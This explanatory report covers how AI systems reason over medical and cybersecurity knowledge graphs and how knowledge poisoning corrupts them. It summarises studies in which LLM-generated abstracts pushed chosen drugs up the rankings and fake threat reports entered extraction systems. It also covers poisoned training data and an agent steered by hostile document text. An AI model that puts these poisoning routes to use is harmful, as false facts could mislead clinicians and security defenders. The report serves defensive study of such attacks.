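# Security risks of AI reasoning over knowledge graphs in medicine and cyber defence

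## Knowledge graphs and how doctors and security analysts use them

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug that treats a disease or a piece of malware that exploits a software flaw. Medical researchers and computer security teams query these databases through AI systems, which combine several stored facts into one answer and can infer facts that the database lacks. Much of the content comes from scientific papers, threat reports and data feeds that outsiders write or can influence. Someone who plants a few false facts in these sources may change the diagnosis, treatment or response to an intrusion that the AI suggests, without breaking into the hospital or company that relies on it. The harm depends on how the AI derives its answer from the stored facts and on who acts on that answer.

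### What a knowledge graph contains

*Bridging data and discovery* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowledge graph as a directed, labelled graph G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes, which stand for things such as genes, drugs or diseases, and E is the set of links, each labelled with a relation. Two nodes and the link between them form a fact, or triple, such as "Mirai, launches, DDoS attack". Mirai is malware that takes over routers, cameras and other small internet-connected devices. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a target with traffic from many machines at once.

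A link's meaning depends on both its direction and its label. A link between a drug and a disease can be labelled "treats" or "must not be given for", and confusing the two reverses the advice. Nodes and links often carry further data, including provenance, which is a record of where a fact came from and who added or changed it.

Biologists kept structured databases long before machines were used to reason over them. Ding and colleagues trace how these databases developed. Early catalogues supported little more than lookup. In the 2000s, shared formal languages let separate databases refer to the same gene or protein, and in the 2010s, researchers used machine learning to predict missing links. Since about 2020, language models have also extracted facts from papers and patents, which once required hand-written rules or human curators. This makes the graphs larger and more up to date, but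 it also brings in text that no curator may have read.

### One question, worked by hand

An analyst notices malware that breaks into devices running BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools common in small devices, and then uses them for DDoS attacks. How can she stop it? Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, use this question as their running example. It has two known starting points (BusyBox and DDoS), one unknown in the middle (the malware) and one unknown at the end (the mitigation). In symbols, the task is to find a mitigation x for which some malware m exists such that:

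BusyBox —targeted by→ m, and DDoS —launched by→ m, and m —mitigated by→ x

If she did this by hand, she would start at BusyBox and follow every "targeted by" link. In a small example graph, these lead to Mirai and to BrickerBot, which is malware that permanently damages devices. She would then follow the "launched by" links from DDoS, which lead to Mirai but not to BrickerBot. Only Mirai meets both conditions. Its "mitigated by" link leads to credential reset, which means replacing the device's passwords. The second condition matters because credential reset is ineffective against BrickerBot.

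If the graph lacks the link between Mirai and DDoS, the "launched by" links no longer lead to Mirai. No malware then meets both conditions, so the search returns nothing, although the graph still holds the right mitigation. Real graphs lack many such links. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) used a medical graph in which 92% of 17,080 diseases had no drug indication, so an exact search for a treatment returns nothing for those diseases. Some of them have no effective drug and others have one that nobody has found or recorded, but the link is missing in both cases, so the graph doesn't show which is true. The time exact matching takes also tends to grow exponentially with the size of the question.

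Embeddings can get around both problems. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a node or a query a position, like coordinates on a map. Training adjusts the numbers so that related items lie close together. The system then computes positions instead of looking up links. Projection uses a node's position to compute where the nodes at the other end of a relation should lie. Intersection combines the positions produced by several conditions into one that fits them all. The node nearest to the final position is the answer.

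In an example with invented numbers, each node has two coordinates and each relation is a fixed shift, the simplest form of projection. BusyBox lies at (1, 4) and "targeted by" shifts a point by (3, −1), so malware that targets BusyBox should lie near (4, 3). DDoS lies at (6, 1) and "launched by" shifts a point by (−2, 1), which gives (4, 2). The estimate for the unknown malware is the midpoint, (4, 2.5). "Mitigated by" adds (1, 3), so the query ends at (5, 5.5). If credential reset lies at (5.2, 5.4) and a browser update at (7, 2), their distances from that point are about 0.2 and 4.0, so credential reset is by far the closer answer. The calculation didn't need the deleted link, because the other facts about Mirai had already put it and its mitigation in roughly the right place.

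Working systems use longer lists and more flexible shifts. Xi and colleagues represented each node as a list of 300 numbers and used small neural networks for projection and intersection, which they trained on question-answer pairs sampled from the graph. For the security graph they chose Query2Box, which represents a set of possible answers as a box instead of a point. The answers that meet two conditions then lie roughly where the two boxes overlap.

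One drawback of this flexibility is that the system gives an answer even when no true one exists, because some node is always nearest. Another is that a node's position depends on the facts around it, so a false fact can move the node and change the answers to questions that never mention that fact.

### Scoring the answers

Embedding systems return a ranked list, and two measures summarise how high a given answer stands in it. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the answer's rank. HIT@5 is the share of queries for which the answer appears among the top five results. Suppose that the right answers to three queries come first, second and tenth:

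MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.53

HIT@5 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

An answer ranked first adds much more to MRR than one ranked lower, while HIT@5 gives equal credit for ranks one to five and none below that. In ordinary testing, the "given answer" is the correct one. Researchers who study attacks apply the same formulas to the answer the attacker wants, so a high score is bad for the user.

Xi and colleagues built a security graph and a medical graph, and measured both before attacking them. The security graph combines reports from CVE, the public numbering system for known software flaws; the US National Vulnerability Database; and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The medical graph combines DrugBank, a drug database; GNBR, a collection of relations that software extracted from biomedical abstracts; and Hetionet, a network that merges many biomedical databases.

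| | Security graph | Medical graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 178,000 | 85,000 |
| Types of relation | 23 | 52 |
| Facts | 996,000 | 5,646,000 |
| First question | Which vulnerability? MRR 0.98, HIT@5 1.00 | Which diagnosis? MRR 0.76, HIT@5 0.87 |
| Second question | Which mitigation? MRR 0.95, HIT@5 0.99 | Which treatment? MRR 0.71, HIT@5 0.89 |

The security system was close to perfect, while the medical one left the right diagnosis out of its top five in about one case in eight. This may be partly because a treatment in the medical graph is linked to 16.2 diagnoses on average, whereas most mitigations belong to a single vulnerability, which leaves less room for confusion.

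Xi and colleagues removed the facts behind the test questions from the graph before training, so that the systems had to infer the answers rather than look them up. The scores therefore measure how well a system recovers the removed facts. Recovering a false fact would raise the score as much as recovering a true one, so good scores are not evidence that the graph's contents are accurate.

### Embedding models, GraphRAG and agents

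Systems in use or under study follow three main designs, which differ in where the inference happens. An embedding model makes inferences from the positions it assigns to entities. It needs no language model, fills gaps in the graph by default and returns a ranked list of answers. The positions don't explain the ranking, so developers have to add a separate tool to show which facts mattered.

GraphRAG grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, compared GraphRAG with plain RAG on reports about cyberattacks. Their plain RAG system cut each report into 600-word passages and gave the model the eight most similar to the question. This works when one passage contains the answer, but it works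 badly when the question is about the connection between a server named in one passage and the malware that contacts it, named in another.

Microsoft's published version of GraphRAG first turns the text into a graph. A language model extracts entities and their relations from each passage and summarises the information about each entity. An algorithm then groups closely connected nodes into communities, and the model summarises each community. For a specific question, "local search" finds the most similar nodes, follows their links, and gives the model the linked facts, the original passages and the community summaries. For broad questions about a whole collection, "global search" combines answers drawn from the community summaries, without searching individual nodes.

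The language model is therefore used well before anyone asks a question, and mistakes at that stage become part of the graph. When Kabra and colleagues fed in reports with watermarks down the page, the model treated stray letters as candidate nodes. Two of their nine reports produced unusable graphs until they cleaned the text, even though nobody had intended any harm.

The third design uses an agent, which is a language model that chooses and uses tools to finish a task. A graph database can be one of those tools. The agent turns the user's request into a database query, examines the result, and decides whether to query again, follow another link or answer. Microsoft, for example, offers tools that let an agent use ordinary language to analyse the graphs in its security product Sentinel. Kabra and colleagues also list a research system, AgCyRAG, whose agents search both text and a graph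 of vulnerabilities and attack methods.

GraphRAG and agents retrieve facts that the graph already holds. When a fact is missing, the language model may fill it in from its training or fail to detect the gap. These methods overlap in practice. A GraphRAG system uses embeddings to find its starting nodes, and an agent may call a GraphRAG search as one of several tools.

### Medicine: drug discovery and the bedside

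Doctors would ask a medical graph much the same kind of two-step question as the analyst, first which disease fits a patient's symptoms, genetic findings and anatomy, and then which treatment suits that disease. Researchers ask which existing drug might work against a disease for which nobody has tried it. Graph reasoning has advanced furthest in this last task, called drug repurposing.

TxGNN, a model by Huang and colleagues, is an example of the embedding design. It learned from PrimeKG, a graph that merges more than 20 data sources, according to *CellAwareGNN*, a paper on a successor model. For a disease with no known drug, TxGNN looks for diseases with similar connections in the graph, such as shared genes, and blends what it has learned about them into the original disease's embedding. It then ranks 7,957 candidate drugs. Huang and colleagues tested it on nine groups of diseases, from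 diabetes to cancers, after deleting every treatment for the group from the training data. On a measure that rewards finding the true drugs without adding false ones, it beat the best rival method in each group, by an average of 25.7% for indications and 18.7% for contraindications (drugs to avoid). For indications, the margin ranged from 0.5% to 59.3%.

TxGNN's explanation tool scores how much each link contributes to a prediction. TxGNN performed almost as well with only the most important 15% of links as with all of them (0.886 against 0.890 on the same measure), but its score fell to 0.628 with only the other 85%. In a pilot study, 12 clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists used these explanations to judge 16 predictions, 12 of them correct. Huang and colleagues call the results encouraging.

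Work of this kind continues, now with language models. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) introduces DrugKLM, which combines the structure of a graph with a language model's reasoning about how a drug acts.

A list of repurposing candidates is a starting point for research, and a bad candidate normally has to get through laboratory work and trials before it reaches a patient. But the barrier is lower than for a new drug, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a use that regulators have not approved. Huang and colleagues found that many of TxGNN's new predictions matched off-label prescriptions in a large healthcare system.

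Most graph systems for bedside use are still prototypes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* describes a gastric cancer system that uses a graph built from Chinese treatment guidelines. Its recommendations agreed with those of specialist teams in 92.96% of cases. The comparison was retrospective, using patients who had already been treated, and agreement with specialists is a weaker result than better outcomes for patients.

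Song, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph*, built a GraphRAG system for the narrower decision of how much intravenous fluid to give around an operation. Two clinicians helped choose eight kinds of node, such as disease, surgery and laboratory test, and 13 kinds of relation. The graph held 6,490 nodes and 15,687 links, making it much smaller than the graphs for drug discovery. On 262 questions drawn from the records of 206 abdominal surgery patients, three language models averaged 71% correct with GraphRAG, 62% with plain document retrieval and about 53% with no retrieval. Even with GraphRAG, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, and Song and colleagues present the system as a candidate for clinical study.

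*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care, 27 of which used GraphRAG. Of the 157 studies, 140 tested their systems only offline, away from clinical work, and three reported real-world deployment or monitoring. Only six of the 27 GraphRAG studies checked the quality of the graph itself, so most of the research teams had little idea how many wrong facts they started from.

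Clinicians already use AI that retrieves medical knowledge, but it usually retrieves text. ClinicalKey AI, from the publisher Elsevier, answers doctors' questions at the point of care with citations. CHAI's *ClinicalKey AI*, an entry in the registry of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a search for passages in Elsevier's library and mentions no knowledge graph. The tool has no access to patient records and is intended to leave decisions to the clinician. *Elsevier makes new Ask AI feature in ClinicalKey available* describes a related feature that also draws only on Elsevier's content, not the open web. Evidence about poisoned graphs does not apply directly to products like these, although poisoned text could still affect them.

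### Security: graphs already at work

In security, graphs are much more common in daily work. Most of that work happens in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how these teams divide their work. Junior analysts sort incoming alarms and pass the serious ones to colleagues who investigate and repair. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and do threat hunting, which means searching for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. All of them depend on threat intelligence, which consists of reports and data feeds about attackers, their tools and their methods.

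An analyst wants to know which vulnerability an intruder is exploiting, what the intruder is likely to do next, and what will stop it. Vulnerability databases help identify the vulnerability and often supply a patch. The common reference for attackers' methods is ATT&CK, which is maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE and links groups of attackers to their campaigns, software and techniques. MITRE (2026) says that both small organisations and the largest companies use it. The catalogue changes often. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists a version 20, released on 13 October, which added campaigns against US water utilities and techniques that involve AI.

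ATT&CK can only include what somebody has already analysed, so security teams also want to extract facts directly from new reports. Kabra and colleagues estimate that an engineer needs two to ten days to turn one good report into working detection rules, and most reports are never turned into rules. Researchers have built several systems to automate this work. One that Kabra and colleagues survey, AttacKG, identified 28,262 uses of attack techniques in 1,515 reports.

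Their own prototype uses GraphRAG to write plans for threat hunting. The plans are meant to detect an attacker's behaviour, which is hard to change, rather than internet addresses and file fingerprints, which an attacker can replace within days. For one report on the Russian hacking group APT28, every detection in the two GraphRAG plans (six in one, eight in the other) would have survived such a replacement, compared with four of the 14 (29%) in the plan from plain retrieval. That is a gain of two to four detections from a single report. Across all nine reports, another language model acting as judge gave plain retrieval the higher overall score five times and GraphRAG four. The prototype is promising, but no one has yet shown that it catches more intruders.

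The products on sale are less experimental. OpenCTI, a threat intelligence platform from the French company Filigran, stores attackers, malware, methods and technical traces as a graph that analysts can explore link by link. Its browser extension turns any web page into a structured threat report with one click, which is convenient but also means that content from the open web can reach the graph in very few steps. Filigran (2025) announced AI agents and an assistant for the platform, and SiliconANGLE's *Filigran launches XTM One to automate threat exposure management with AI agents* (2026) reports on another product, whose agents carry threat intelligence through to "validated defensive action".

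Microsoft Sentinel uses graphs to record events in an organisation's own systems. The nodes include users, devices and sign-ins, and the links record what happened between them. An analyst can find out who received a phishing email, who clicked on it, and which of those clicks the company's filter let through. *Announcing public preview of custom graphs in Microsoft Sentinel* (ManojRaheja, 2026) describes a preview, open since April, that lets customers design their own graphs and add data from other companies' products. AI agents can also use these graphs. The server that connects agents to Sentinel's data became generally available in November 2025 (OmriAmdursky, 2025, *Microsoft Sentinel MCP server*). Because these facts come from system logs rather than published reports, a false blog post would not alter them, but an intruder's actions also leave entries in those logs.

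## How false statements get into a medical or security graph

Most false statements in a knowledge graph come from outside sources. A researcher may have made an honest mistake, a company may have invented its data, or an attacker may have written a paper or blog post hoping that software would read it. Only the last is knowledge poisoning, which means planting false statements in a graph or its sources. But the graph stores all three in the same form, and a process that lets errors through will usually let attacks through too.

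### From a sentence to a stored fact

An outsider can most easily add false statements through the text that graph-building software reads. In medicine, much of this text comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. Members of the public can't add to it directly, but publishers submit records and the library vets journals rather than individual articles, so an author only has to get past the editors and reviewers of one accepted journal. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have looser checks. Any researcher who registers can submit a manuscript to bioRxiv or medRxiv. Screeners look for plagiarism, non-scientific content and obvious dangers to public health, but they don't judge whether the results are right.

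Security teams read vendor reports, news sites, blogs, social media and criminal forums, and much of this material has no editor. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) describes early systems that turned tweets and vulnerability records into graphs, and lists blogs, social media and the dark web as places where an attacker could poison them. In January 2021, Google's threat analysts found that government-backed hackers had created fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits to target security researchers (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, 2021).

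Software then turns the sentences into facts. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built a medical graph with the method behind GNBR, one of the sources of Xi and colleagues' medical graph. One program marks the names of drugs, genes and diseases in each sentence. Another works out the grammar and finds the shortest chain of words connecting two names. In "drug A relieved the symptoms of disease B", the chain runs through "relieved" and "symptoms". The relation, here "treats", comes from a table that researchers compiled by grouping and labelling such chains. If sentences give different relations for the same pair, the software keeps the most common one.

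No step in this procedure tests whether a sentence is true. The vote gives some protection to a pair that hundreds of papers discuss, because one false sentence will be outvoted, but if no paper has connected a drug and a disease before, a single sentence is enough to decide the vote.

Yang and colleagues measured how easily extraction methods accept a false link. They picked 2,000 pairs of drugs and diseases that had no link in the graph and, for each pair, put the two names into a real abstract in place of the original ones. They then ran four extraction methods on the altered abstracts, one designed for biomedical text and three for general use. Every method linked at least 30% of the pairs. A few words around the two names were often enough to produce a link. When the researchers also replaced 60% of the words at random, so that the text no longer read like normal English, the methods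 still linked at least 20% of the pairs.

Extraction can also produce a false statement from a true report. *BEACON* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes why security reports are difficult for language models. Gmail may be the product under attack in one report and the tool for sending phishing emails in another. Microsoft may be the victim or the company that published the report. ATT&CK has separate entries for reaching another machine with a valid login and reaching it through a software flaw. If a model confuses the two, a defender may reset passwords when the machine needs a patch.

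Language models may also return items that appear nowhere in the report, because they generate their output instead of copying it. Some of these additions may come from the model's training data, which attackers can also poison. NYU Langone describes a simulated attack in which false medical text made up as little as 0.001% of a model's training data and still significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The experiment tested language models without a graph, so it doesn't show how often such errors would be stored as facts.

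After extracting facts from the text, the builder has to decide which names refer to the same thing. This is hard because each security company has its own naming scheme. Li and colleagues found three reports on one campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite that called the attackers Cl0p, Clop and Graceful Spider. Software that compares spellings will match the first two names and miss the third, which splits the group's activities between two nodes. The same software may merge APT40 and APT41, which are different groups. Language models may instead merge two separate campaigns because the same group carried out both and the reports describe them together.

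Merging two entities by mistake can do more damage than adding one false statement, because the merged node gets all the links of both. If a graph treats APT40 and APT41 as one group, an analyst who asks about either will also get the other's techniques, even though every source report is accurate. Abbreviations cause the same problem in medical text. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and the treatments have little in common.

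### Imports, open editing and direct access

Builders copy many facts into a graph from databases that already have the right structure, instead of extracting them from text. DrugBank, for example, employs curators who read papers and drug labels and enter what they find. An outsider can't write to DrugBank but can publish a paper that a curator might use. Importing from such a database is usually safer than extracting facts from raw text, but any error the curators miss spreads to every graph that copies it. Xi and colleagues built their medical graph from both DrugBank and Hetionet, which itself draws on DrugBank, so a wrong DrugBank entry could enter their graph twice and appear to have two independent sources.

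Almost anyone can change most entries in Wikidata, the open database that supports Wikipedia. Changes appear at once, and volunteers correct mistakes afterwards. If a graph copies a false statement before volunteers remove it, the statement will stay in the graph after it is gone from Wikidata.

| Source | Who can add material | Check before it appears | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Publishers of accepted journals | The journal's peer review | Days |
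| bioRxiv, medRxiv | Any registered researcher | Basic screening | Days |
| DrugBank | Its own curators | Curators' reading of papers and labels | Until the next release |
| Wikidata | Almost anyone | None for most entries | None |
| CVE | Several hundred authorised organisations, at anyone's request | One organisation's decision | Hours to months |
| NVD | NIST, which copies CVE records and adds details | None for the copied record | Short for the record, a day to indefinite for the details |
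| ATT&CK | MITRE staff; anyone can propose a change | MITRE's review | About six months |
| Shared threat feeds | Members, or anyone with a free account | Often none | Minutes |

A record enters the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in two stages. Anyone who thinks they have found a flaw can ask for a CVE number, and a CVE numbering authority, often the maker of the affected software, decides whether to issue one. The NVD then copies the record, and staff at NIST, the US standards agency, add a severity score and a list of affected products, a step NIST calls enrichment.

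NIST can no longer enrich every record in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST (2026) reports that it has been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, and SecurityWeek reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. Since April 2026, NIST has prioritised flaws that attackers are known to be using, which it aims to enrich within a day, and flaws in critical software or software that federal agencies use. Every other record still enters the database, but NIST marks it "Not Scheduled".

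NIST also no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one, as The Hacker News (2026) explains. Enrichment gave defenders a second opinion, though it never tested whether a flaw existed. Many records now carry only the score from the organisation that issued the number, which may be the company that sold the faulty product. A graph built from the NVD will also be missing more links between flaws and products than before.

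Shared threat feeds are the fastest route for false statements. On some of them, anyone with a free account can post a list of suspicious addresses or files, and subscribers' systems import it automatically. Ranade and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at the security company McAfee uploaded altered versions of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, a service that accepts suspicious files from anyone. Detection systems at several organisations relied on VirusTotal's data and classified the altered files as members of that ransomware family.

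Someone with write access to the graph, such as an employee or an intruder with a stolen password, can add false statements directly. An AI agent with permission to change the graph is another possible route, because hostile text in a document may influence what the agent stores. Yang and colleagues consider direct access an unrealistic assumption for most attacks on medical graphs, and it does require an insider or a break-in, while a false paper requires neither. Much of the research on poisoned graphs still assumes direct access, because adding a link by hand is the simplest way to measure its effect.

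### Why medicine curates and security hurries

Medical facts tend to last. The protein a drug binds to does not change from year to year, so doctors lose little if a curator takes months to record it, but a wrong treatment may injure a patient. In security, a delay may do more harm than a mistake, because a warning about an internet address or file is of little use once the attacker has replaced it. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites a study that found tweets about security flaws up to 148 days before the NVD disclosed them, a head start that a team loses if it waits for the official record.

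Many security teams use only sources they trust. Shafee and colleagues argue that lists of trusted sources are hard to keep up to date, because good sources decline, disappear or are taken over by attackers. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that there may be little information about a threat that has just emerged, so a false report is more likely to be among the few documents a system retrieves. Checking a report against others works least well in the first days of a threat, when defenders most want an answer.

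Both fields have exceptions to this contrast. ATT&CK is a security source, but experts edit it and release it on a slow schedule, much like a medical database. Medical graphs became more like security graphs during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers included preprints because peer review was too slow. The disease was new and little had been published about it, so there was less evidence to contradict a false claim. A graph's exposure to false statements therefore depends more on its sources and how recent its topic is than on which field it serves.

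### One false abstract among 3.8 million

Yang and colleagues' study is the most detailed test of how a false medical paper might affect a graph. In their scenario, someone publishes a false paper to promote a drug, and graph builders collect it along with other papers. Their graph came from 3,818,528 paper abstracts and contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. An embedding model could rank all the drugs by how relevant they seemed to any given disease.

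They first added a single "treats" link by hand between a drug and a target disease, without using any false text. The share of drugs ranked in the top ten for their target disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. All three embedding methods they tried were vulnerable. ConvE changed least because it shares most of its trained parameters across the whole graph, so a single new link has less influence on any one node.

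The researchers then built Scorpius, a system that can add a link to the graph only through a paper. It searches for a missing link that would raise the drug's rank without seeming too implausible. The link need not directly connect the drug and the disease. ChatGPT writes an abstract that implies the link, and a smaller biomedical language model rewrites it. Yang and colleagues added each abstract to the millions of real ones, rebuilt the graph, filtered out suspicious-looking links and ranked the drugs again. They tested 400 drug-disease pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs that papers mention most often with five randomly chosen diseases.

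One abstract was enough to move 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The article's main text does not state how strict the filter was for this figure, but it does say that ranks rose substantially at the low and medium levels and less at the high one. The 71.3% is therefore not evidence that Scorpius can get past a strict filter, though the strict filter also removed many true links. The figure is also not comparable with the 64.3% from the earlier test, in which the added link always ran directly from the drug to the disease.

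Making a drug look relevant to every disease at once proved harder. The researchers ranked drugs with PageRank, which gives a node a high score when other important nodes point to it. Each extra link raised the drug further, until the effect levelled off at about ten links. Of the ten drugs that gained most, four needed only four links to reach the top ten. Links that came from generated abstracts raised drugs much less than links added by hand.

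Rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones, probably because one false link is a large share of the evidence about a drug with five links but a negligible share for a drug with 500. New drugs are the extreme case. The researchers simulated them by deleting all of a drug's existing links, so the false link was almost the only evidence about it. A commercial motive is also easiest to imagine for new drugs. The main test used the 80 most common drugs, so its results may understate the risk for new ones.

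Larger graphs with more types of node resisted the attack better, probably because each node had more true links to counter the false ones. But when Yang and colleagues expanded their graph to 120,000 nodes of ten types with material from PrimeKG, the graph behind TxGNN, Scorpius still produced strong results against the low filter.

They also compared a graph built from a year of bioRxiv preprints with one built from PubMed's peer-reviewed articles. For a chosen drug and disease, the preprint graph was more vulnerable at every filter level, which they attribute to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. That may be right, but the number of links could also explain the difference. They matched the two graphs by number of nodes, not links, and the peer-reviewed graph drew on a much larger body of literature. If its nodes had more links each, it would have been less vulnerable even if peer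 review made no difference.

These results are far from showing harm to patients. Yang and colleagues didn't submit their abstracts anywhere, so the experiment starts after a journal or preprint server has already accepted the false paper. Their human evaluators couldn't easily tell the abstracts from ones that people had written, but a reviewer would see a full paper with methods and data. They also chose the diseases at random, so a pharmacologist might dismiss many of the resulting pairs at a glance. Above all, the study simulates drug discovery, where a place in the top ten leads to more research, and no doctor used the graph to choose a treatment.

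### Fake threat reports

Ranade and colleagues did the equivalent work for security three years earlier with a much weaker language model. They further trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a real text, the model wrote a false continuation. In one case, it described APT41, a Chinese group, as Russian.

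Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then judged a mixture of real and generated texts, without using a search engine. They accepted 206 of 280 real samples as true (74%) and 220 of 280 fakes (79%). Overall, 47.5% of their answers were correct, slightly worse than chance. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its counts.) The participants noticed clumsy language, and most of the fakes they caught had more of it. They often missed fakes that combined unrelated products and attack methods if the sentences were fluent.

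The researchers also fed a generated text about the SolarWinds hack into a working extraction system. In that attack, discovered in 2020, intruders reached thousands of organisations through an update to network-monitoring software. The system took two false attack methods from the text and linked them to the campaign. A query for the campaign's methods then returned two true results and two false ones. The false ones were vague phrases that a careful analyst might have questioned, but the graph did not distinguish them from the true ones. This single example shows that a fake report can enter a graph, but not how often that would happen.

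Later tests have mostly repeated the part about human readers. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, showed 100 short texts, half of them generated, to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals. Average accuracy was 50%, and participants mistook 57% of the generated texts for human writing. The researchers had selected their model's most realistic output, so its average output would probably have fooled participants less often. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) also tested people on generated threat intelligence and, according to Jia and colleagues' summary, found that they couldn't recognise it whatever their background.

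Some language models did much better than the people. On the same 100 texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 87% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85%, while Llama 4 managed 66% and GPT-4o 52%. Newer models may well do better. But Pietrzak and colleagues tested whether people and models could spot machine-written text, not whether they could spot false text. Honest analysts now use AI to draft reports, so a filter that rejected all machine-written text would lose good intelligence, and it would still admit false reports written by people.

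Many security systems first apply an even simpler filter, which checks only whether a text is about security. Shafee and colleagues wrote irrelevant texts that imitated the vocabulary and format of security warnings. A specialised classifier accepted up to 97% of them, and GPT-4o accepted 75%. Such texts waste analysts' time even if nobody believes them. They can do lasting harm if the system later trains the classifier on the texts it accepted, because the classifier then learns from its mistakes as if they were correct.

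### Error, fraud and attack in real sources

The researchers in the experiments above did not release their false texts. False content has reached real, trusted sources in other cases, though none of those described below is a known attack on a knowledge graph. Shafee and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose confirmed poisoning of a threat intelligence platform, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

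The vulnerability record CVE-2020-19909, which concerned the widely used data-transfer program curl, was probably an error. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the project received a report of the problem in July 2019, judged it an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and fixed it two days later. In August 2023, a CVE record for the same bug appeared. The developers learned of it three days later from a message to their mailing list. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) that the project couldn't find out who had filed it. He asked for the record's removal, but the CVE programme only marked it "disputed". The record's severity score was later lowered to 3.3 out of 10.

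An extraction program that ignores the "disputed" label would still store the flaw as a fact. People told Stenberg that the only effective remedy was for curl to become a numbering authority, which would give it control over records about its own software, and it became one in 2024. Smaller projects may not have time to do the same. The case shows that an anonymous person could put a false claim into the official list without the software's makers knowing. A database that imports the record would store the claim whether that person was careless or malicious.

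Medicine's best-known case looks like fraud. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients, which reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, died more often. The data came from Surgisphere, a small US company that said it had collected records from 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization suspended its own trial of the drug within days. Outside researchers then noticed numbers that couldn't be right, and Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data. On 4 June, *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another that used the company's data.

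Peer review at two leading medical journals had failed to stop these papers, so a graph restricted to such journals would still have contained their claims. The retraction came in under two weeks, which is unusually quick. Anyone maintaining a graph then needed to delete the Surgisphere evidence without replacing it with the opposite conclusion, because large trials soon found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help patients in hospital with COVID-19.

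Most retractions attract far less attention. PubMed keeps a retracted paper's record and labels it, but a graph built from an earlier copy will hold the paper's claims until somebody rebuilds the graph or checks for retractions. Human reviewers often miss retractions too. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warn that reviewers unknowingly cite retracted papers in systematic reviews, which are meant to summarise all the good evidence on a question, and that most of the affected reviews remain uncorrected a year after the reviewers learn of the problem.

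Some of these papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated research. Their customers want publications for their careers and probably have no interest in knowledge graphs. But investigators have found series of papers that reuse one template with a different gene or cancer each time, which closely resembles the name-swapping that fooled Yang and colleagues' extraction methods. Language models make such papers cheaper to produce. In Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, the research-integrity specialist Elisabeth Bik says that even chatbots that don't write a fake paper outright may offer suggestions that help the user make one. It is unclear how many fabricated facts the large medical graphs hold, and Zhao and colleagues' review suggests that few builders are looking for them.

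In security, Shafee and colleagues describe fraudsters who announce major data breaches on web forums and offer to sell data that are invented or come from an old leak. News sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat the claim before anyone has verified it, and defenders then spend time on a breach that never happened. The sellers want money from other criminals, and the false reports in the feeds are a side effect.

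The closest thing to a deliberate attack on medical sources was an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team. In early 2024, they invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the stated funders included the Galactic Triad, and one preprint said outright that it was made up.

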